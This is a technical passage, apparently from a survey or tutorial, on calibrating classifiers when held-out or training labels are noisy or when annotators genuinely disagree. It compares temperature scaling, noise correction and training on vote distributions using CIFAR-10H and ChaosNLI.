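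The checked examples should be a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive in use, and the expert should see neither the recorded label nor the prediction. If the expert has very little time, they can check just the examples where the prediction and the recorded label disagree, which are 278 of 1,000 in the opening example. Counting all the other predictions as correct would overestimate accuracy there by only 0.2 points. This shortcut fails if the network has learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, so checking some of the agreements is also worthwhile.

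### Choosing a method without enough clean labels

When the noise rate is known, the natural choice is the bin correction by Penso and colleagues, followed by the corrected temperature. The exact rate is known when the noise is deliberate, as in the systems Penso describes, where people protect their privacy by randomising their own labels with a set probability before sharing them. More often, an expert checks some of the labels to estimate the rate, and it may then be more useful to measure accuracy directly on the checked labels. In the opening example, checking 400 labels gives the noise rate with a standard error of 2 points, which makes the corrected accuracy uncertain by about 2.3 points, however large the noisy test set is. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on the same 400 examples gives a standard error of only 1.5 points. The noisy set is still useful for comparing the bins, because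 400 clean labels would be too few for that.

If several annotators labeled each example, Hanada and Futami's corrected labels are the better choice for two-class problems, ideally with Platt scaling or bins. Three annotators are better than two because the estimate then does not depend on finding two groups with clearly different shares of each class. For more than two classes, one could estimate a noise matrix from the repeated labels and use it in the bin correction, but neither paper tests this.

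Even with a single noisy label per example and an unknown noise rate, one can calculate a range for the true accuracy. If 72.2% of the predictions match the recorded labels and the noise is symmetric, the noise rate cannot exceed 27.8%, since the accuracy would otherwise be above 100%. The true accuracy therefore lies between 72.2% and 100%. A classifier with an average confidence of 0.65 must be underconfident overall, whatever the noise rate, while one with an average confidence of 0.85 could be overconfident or underconfident. Under symmetric noise, a negative signed gap on noisy labels therefore reflects real underconfidence, apart from chance, but a positive gap may come entirely from the wrong labels. On the medical images, ordinary scaling wrongly raised the temperature because of a positive gap.

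LWCal is an option for noisy held-out labels if the data are tabular, there are two classes, and most inputs clearly belong to one of them. If more than about 40% of the held-out labels differ from the classifier's predictions, Liu and colleagues advise auditing the labels before setting any new confidence thresholds.

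## When annotators disagree because the case is ambiguous

The corrections for noisy held-out labels assume that every example has one true label and that any other label is a mistake. But careful annotators disagree when a photograph is blurred or a sentence has two readings. Removing that disagreement from the training labels makes a classifier overconfident.

### Three meanings of 0.7

Suppose ten careful annotators look at a photograph, and seven say "cat" and three say "dog". A probability of 0.7 for "cat" could then refer to any of these:

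- The true label: 70% of photographs like this one show a cat.
- The next annotator's label: another person from the same pool would say "cat" with probability 0.7, mistakes included.
- The spread of competent judgement: 70% of competent people would say "cat" after a proper look.

| Situation | True label is "cat" | Next annotator says "cat" | Competent people who see a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat, annotators wrong 30% of the time | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
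| Blurred photograph, no mistakes | not settled by the votes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blurred photograph, 10% mistakes | not settled by the votes | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the photograph is clear, the "dog" votes are errors, and training should correct for them unless the goal is to predict what annotators will write. If it is blurred and nobody made a mistake, 0.7 correctly describes how opinion is split, and raising it to 1 would hide that split. In the last row, 75% of competent people see a cat, but annotators enter the other label by mistake 10% of the time, so the share of "cat" labels is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

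The true label can differ from what most people see. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, give the example of a digit that someone wrote as a 7 but most readers take for a 1. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), vote shares are calibrated if, among questions with the same shares, each option is correct at a rate equal to its share. One could test this by checking what 100 photographs with a 7-to-3 vote for "cat" actually show. If about 70 show cats, 0.7 is the right probability for the true label. But if each annotator independently errs 30% of the time, and cats and dogs are equally common, about 97 will show cats, since 1/(1 + (3/7)⁴) = 0.97.

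### Why one label per example cannot separate error from ambiguity

Wrong labels and ambiguous inputs can produce the same recorded labels. For example, 1,000 blurred photographs that 70% of people see as cats and 30% see as dogs would get about 700 "cat" labels and 300 "dog" labels. So would 1,000 clear photographs of cats if 30% of the labels were wrong. However, the correct probability of "cat" is 0.70 for each photograph in the first set and 1.00 for each in the second.

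A second label for each photograph doesn't distinguish the two sets either, because two independent annotators would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in both. Comparing the votes with those on clear photographs helps. If annotators mislabel only 5% of clear photographs, three or more annotators out of ten will be wrong on about 1% of them, so a 7-to-3 vote suggests ambiguity. This reasoning requires many votes per photograph and a separate check of how often annotators make mistakes.

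*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes the usual solutions as extra constraints or several labels per example. Either can build in the assumption that disagreement is error. Hanada and Futami, for example, state that their target is one hidden true outcome, not the distribution of judgements. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* chooses the "cleanest" explanation of the labels, the one that makes the predicted probabilities for different inputs as distinct as possible. This is correct if some inputs belong to each class with certainty. But if even the clearest cat and dog photographs in a dataset divide competent people 90 to 10, the cleanest explanation treats that division as 10% label error. Correcting for this supposed error raises the majority-class probability from 0.90 to 1.00 for the clearest photographs,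 and from 0.70 to 0.75 for a photograph that divides people 7 to 3.

Asking annotators for their reasons helps distinguish ambiguity from error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

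By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so the original disagreement came from both mistakes and real variation. The pairs came from a dataset selected for disagreement, so these figures do not apply to ordinary data. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but it was less reliable than people.

### The case against calibrating to the majority

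Two datasets have enough votes to estimate how much annotators disagree on each item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of several thousand language items, all of which an earlier group of five annotators had disagreed on.

Baan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration to the majority label makes no sense for items on which annotators disagree. A classifier that always output the exact shares of the human vote would have 100% accuracy, because its top class would always match the majority, but its confidence would be lower wherever people disagreed. On the photograph with seven of ten votes for "cat", it would look underconfident by 30 points. On part of ChaosNLI, predictions that matched the human vote shares had an ECE of 25 points, while the language model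 RoBERTa had an ECE of 14 points, or 3 after temperature scaling.

"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" proposes comparing the prediction with the annotators' votes separately for each item. Its main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares, which is zero when the two match exactly. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's average only from 0.26 to 0.22.

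Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism but keep the ECE. They replace the majority label with that of a randomly drawn annotator and average over 100 draws, so the target is the next annotator's label. Their artificial dataset included a group of inputs on which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points but raised it against random annotators from 6.3 to 9.6. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the method increased confidence where annotators disagreed.

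On CIFAR-10H, fitting the temperature of a 50-layer network to majority labels left an ECE of 4.3 points, measured against the labels of randomly chosen annotators. Fitting it to the full distribution of votes for each image left 1.5 points, and so did fitting it to one randomly chosen vote per image. One vote per image is enough because the temperature is a single parameter and chance differences between votes average out over thousands of images. The vote has to be chosen at random because majority labels don't show how often annotators disagreed.

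Errors on individual items can still cancel in an average ECE. The item-by-item measure detects them, but it needs many votes per item, because the share of "cat" among ten votes has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) addresses new inputs, which have no annotator votes. It trains a separate model of each prolific annotator, combines the models' predictions into an estimated crowd distribution, and calibrates the majority-label classifier towards that distribution.

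Other researchers doubt that one set of probabilities can represent both human variation and the risk of model error. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that equal probabilities for all answers could mean that every answer is plausible or that the model's prediction is unreliable. They propose using the probabilities to represent human variation and estimating the risk of model error separately. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) adds that how closely a model matches human judgements is not a measure of how good the resulting decisions are.

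### Temperature scaling against human label distributions

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measures how much worse calibration is when the temperature is fitted to single labels rather than to the spread of annotators' votes. It covers nine configurations. Three are image networks with 11 to 44 million parameters, tested on CIFAR-10H. The other six come from testing three sizes of the BERT language model, with 66 to 340 million parameters, on each of two parts of ChaosNLI.

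Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels in a validation set and another to the full vote distributions of half the test items. Both were then compared on the other half using the Brier score, with vote shares in place of the true label. For scale, predicting 0.95 and 0.05 when people split 0.70 to 0.30 gives a score of 0.125. The table shows how much worse the single-label temperature did, averaged over three runs:

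| Test data | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, items from SNLI | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, items from MNLI | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The average gap was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to the full distributions was about 1.3 times the temperature fitted to single labels for images, and 2.2 to 3.5 times for language. Isotonic regression produced similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

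The sign of the gap is not very informative, because Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the score used in the comparison. The size is more informative, but for language it probably reflects both the kind of label and a difference between the validation examples and the ChaosNLI items, which were selected for disagreement. A temperature fitted to majority labels on similar items should give a low ECE against majority labels. On the MNLI items, however, the single-label temperature left the smallest model with an ECE of 24 points against majority labels, while the second temperature left it with 4.

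The results of Tao, Luo and colleagues support this explanation. They fitted both temperatures on the same items and found Brier gaps of 0.017 and 0.020 for two language models on ChaosNLI, and 0.002 and 0.004 for two image networks on CIFAR-10H. The models differ from Dogah's, but the image gap is about the same and the language gap is much smaller. The language gap is still larger than the image gap, by a factor of about six instead of nearly 30.

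Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on CIFAR-10H and the SNLI items. The evidence is weak because the differences between the image networks are tiny, and the largest language model was right on only 53% of the SNLI items, compared with 75% for the smallest. Dogah considers the opposite trend on the MNLI items inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50% to 53%, and the same doubt applies to the largest model on SNLI.

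### Training on the votes

A network can learn the spread directly if the training labels contain it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained 18-layer networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images in several ways:

| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 7.0 points | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 6.0 points | 0.63 |
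| Full vote distribution | 86.9% | 1.9 points | 0.51 |
| One random vote per image, redrawn every epoch | 87.0% | 1.9 points | 0.51 |

The last two methods have the same expected cross-entropy, which explains their similar results. But when the researchers kept each drawn vote for 50 epochs instead of redrawing it, the log loss rose to 0.67, presumably because the network had time to memorise the votes. One random vote per example is therefore enough to fit a temperature but not to train a large network.

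Label smoothing cannot replace the votes because it adds the same uncertainty to every example. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested five smoothing strengths on ChaosNLI. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 for training on the full distributions. Ordinary training looked better than training on the votes when ECE was measured against majority labels (3.6 points against 9.8), which is the distortion Baan, Aziz and colleagues had described.

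Kohli also varied the number of votes per item. About ten votes gave most of the possible improvement in the predicted probabilities, but identifying the items people disagree on took 20 to 50. These numbers may differ for other tasks.

New votes can also correct wrong labels, so the benefit of preserving disagreement is hard to isolate. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues collected about six new annotations per image for a set of handwritten digits. On images that divided the annotators, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the network's probabilities instead of the vote shares. For their strongest network, it was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with the vote distributions. Keeping the disagreement therefore helped more than correcting the labels. The study used small networks and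 simple images, so the relative benefits may differ in other settings.

### How each loss treats disagreement

The table applies the earlier formulas to the 7-to-3 photograph, assuming unlimited data in which 70% of the labels for such photographs are "cat" and 30% are "dog". The last column shows when each result matches the spread of judgements among competent annotators.

| Training method | Probability of "cat" | Right if the photograph is |
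|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared loss | 0.70 | blurred, with no mistakes |
| Cross-entropy, corrected for 10% cat-dog mistakes | 0.75 | blurred, with 10% mistakes |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.84 | blurred, with about 21% mistakes |
| Cross-entropy, corrected for 30% cat-dog mistakes | 1.00 | clear, with 30% mistakes |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | clear |
| Cross-entropy on majority labels | 1.00 | clear |

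Strictly proper losses preserve whatever disagreement the labels contain, including disagreement caused by mistakes. Mean absolute error discards all of it, and generalised cross-entropy discards part of it. Taking a majority vote before training has the same effect as mean absolute error, even if the loss is strictly proper.

Noise correction can keep or remove the disagreement that comes from ambiguity, depending on the noise matrix. If the matrix contains only the mistakes that annotators make on clear examples, correction removes those mistakes and keeps the real disagreement. If someone estimates the matrix by counting every vote against the majority as an error, correction removes the real disagreement too. For photographs on which 30% of votes go against the majority, that matrix has a noise rate of 30%.

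### Questions to settle before training

1. Does each example have a true answer that someone could find out? A biopsy can settle what a skin lesion is, but no test can settle whether a remark is offensive. Without such an answer, the target has to be a distribution of judgements.
2. Whose judgements count, and what were the annotators told? Baan and colleagues cite a distinction between instructions that invite different views and instructions that prescribe one consistent reading. Under the second kind, a deviation is an error by definition.
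3. How often do annotators make mistakes on clear examples? A few dozen such examples mixed into the work give a rough rate, and asking for explanations helps with the difficult ones.
4. Did anyone keep the individual votes? If so, cross-entropy on those votes is the natural starting point. If only majority labels remain, no choice of loss can recover the disagreement, and collecting new votes for a sample is more useful.
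5. Do the validation and test labels have the same target as the training labels? A classifier trained to reproduce the spread will look underconfident against majority labels, and ordinary temperature scaling on those labels would then undo what it learned.
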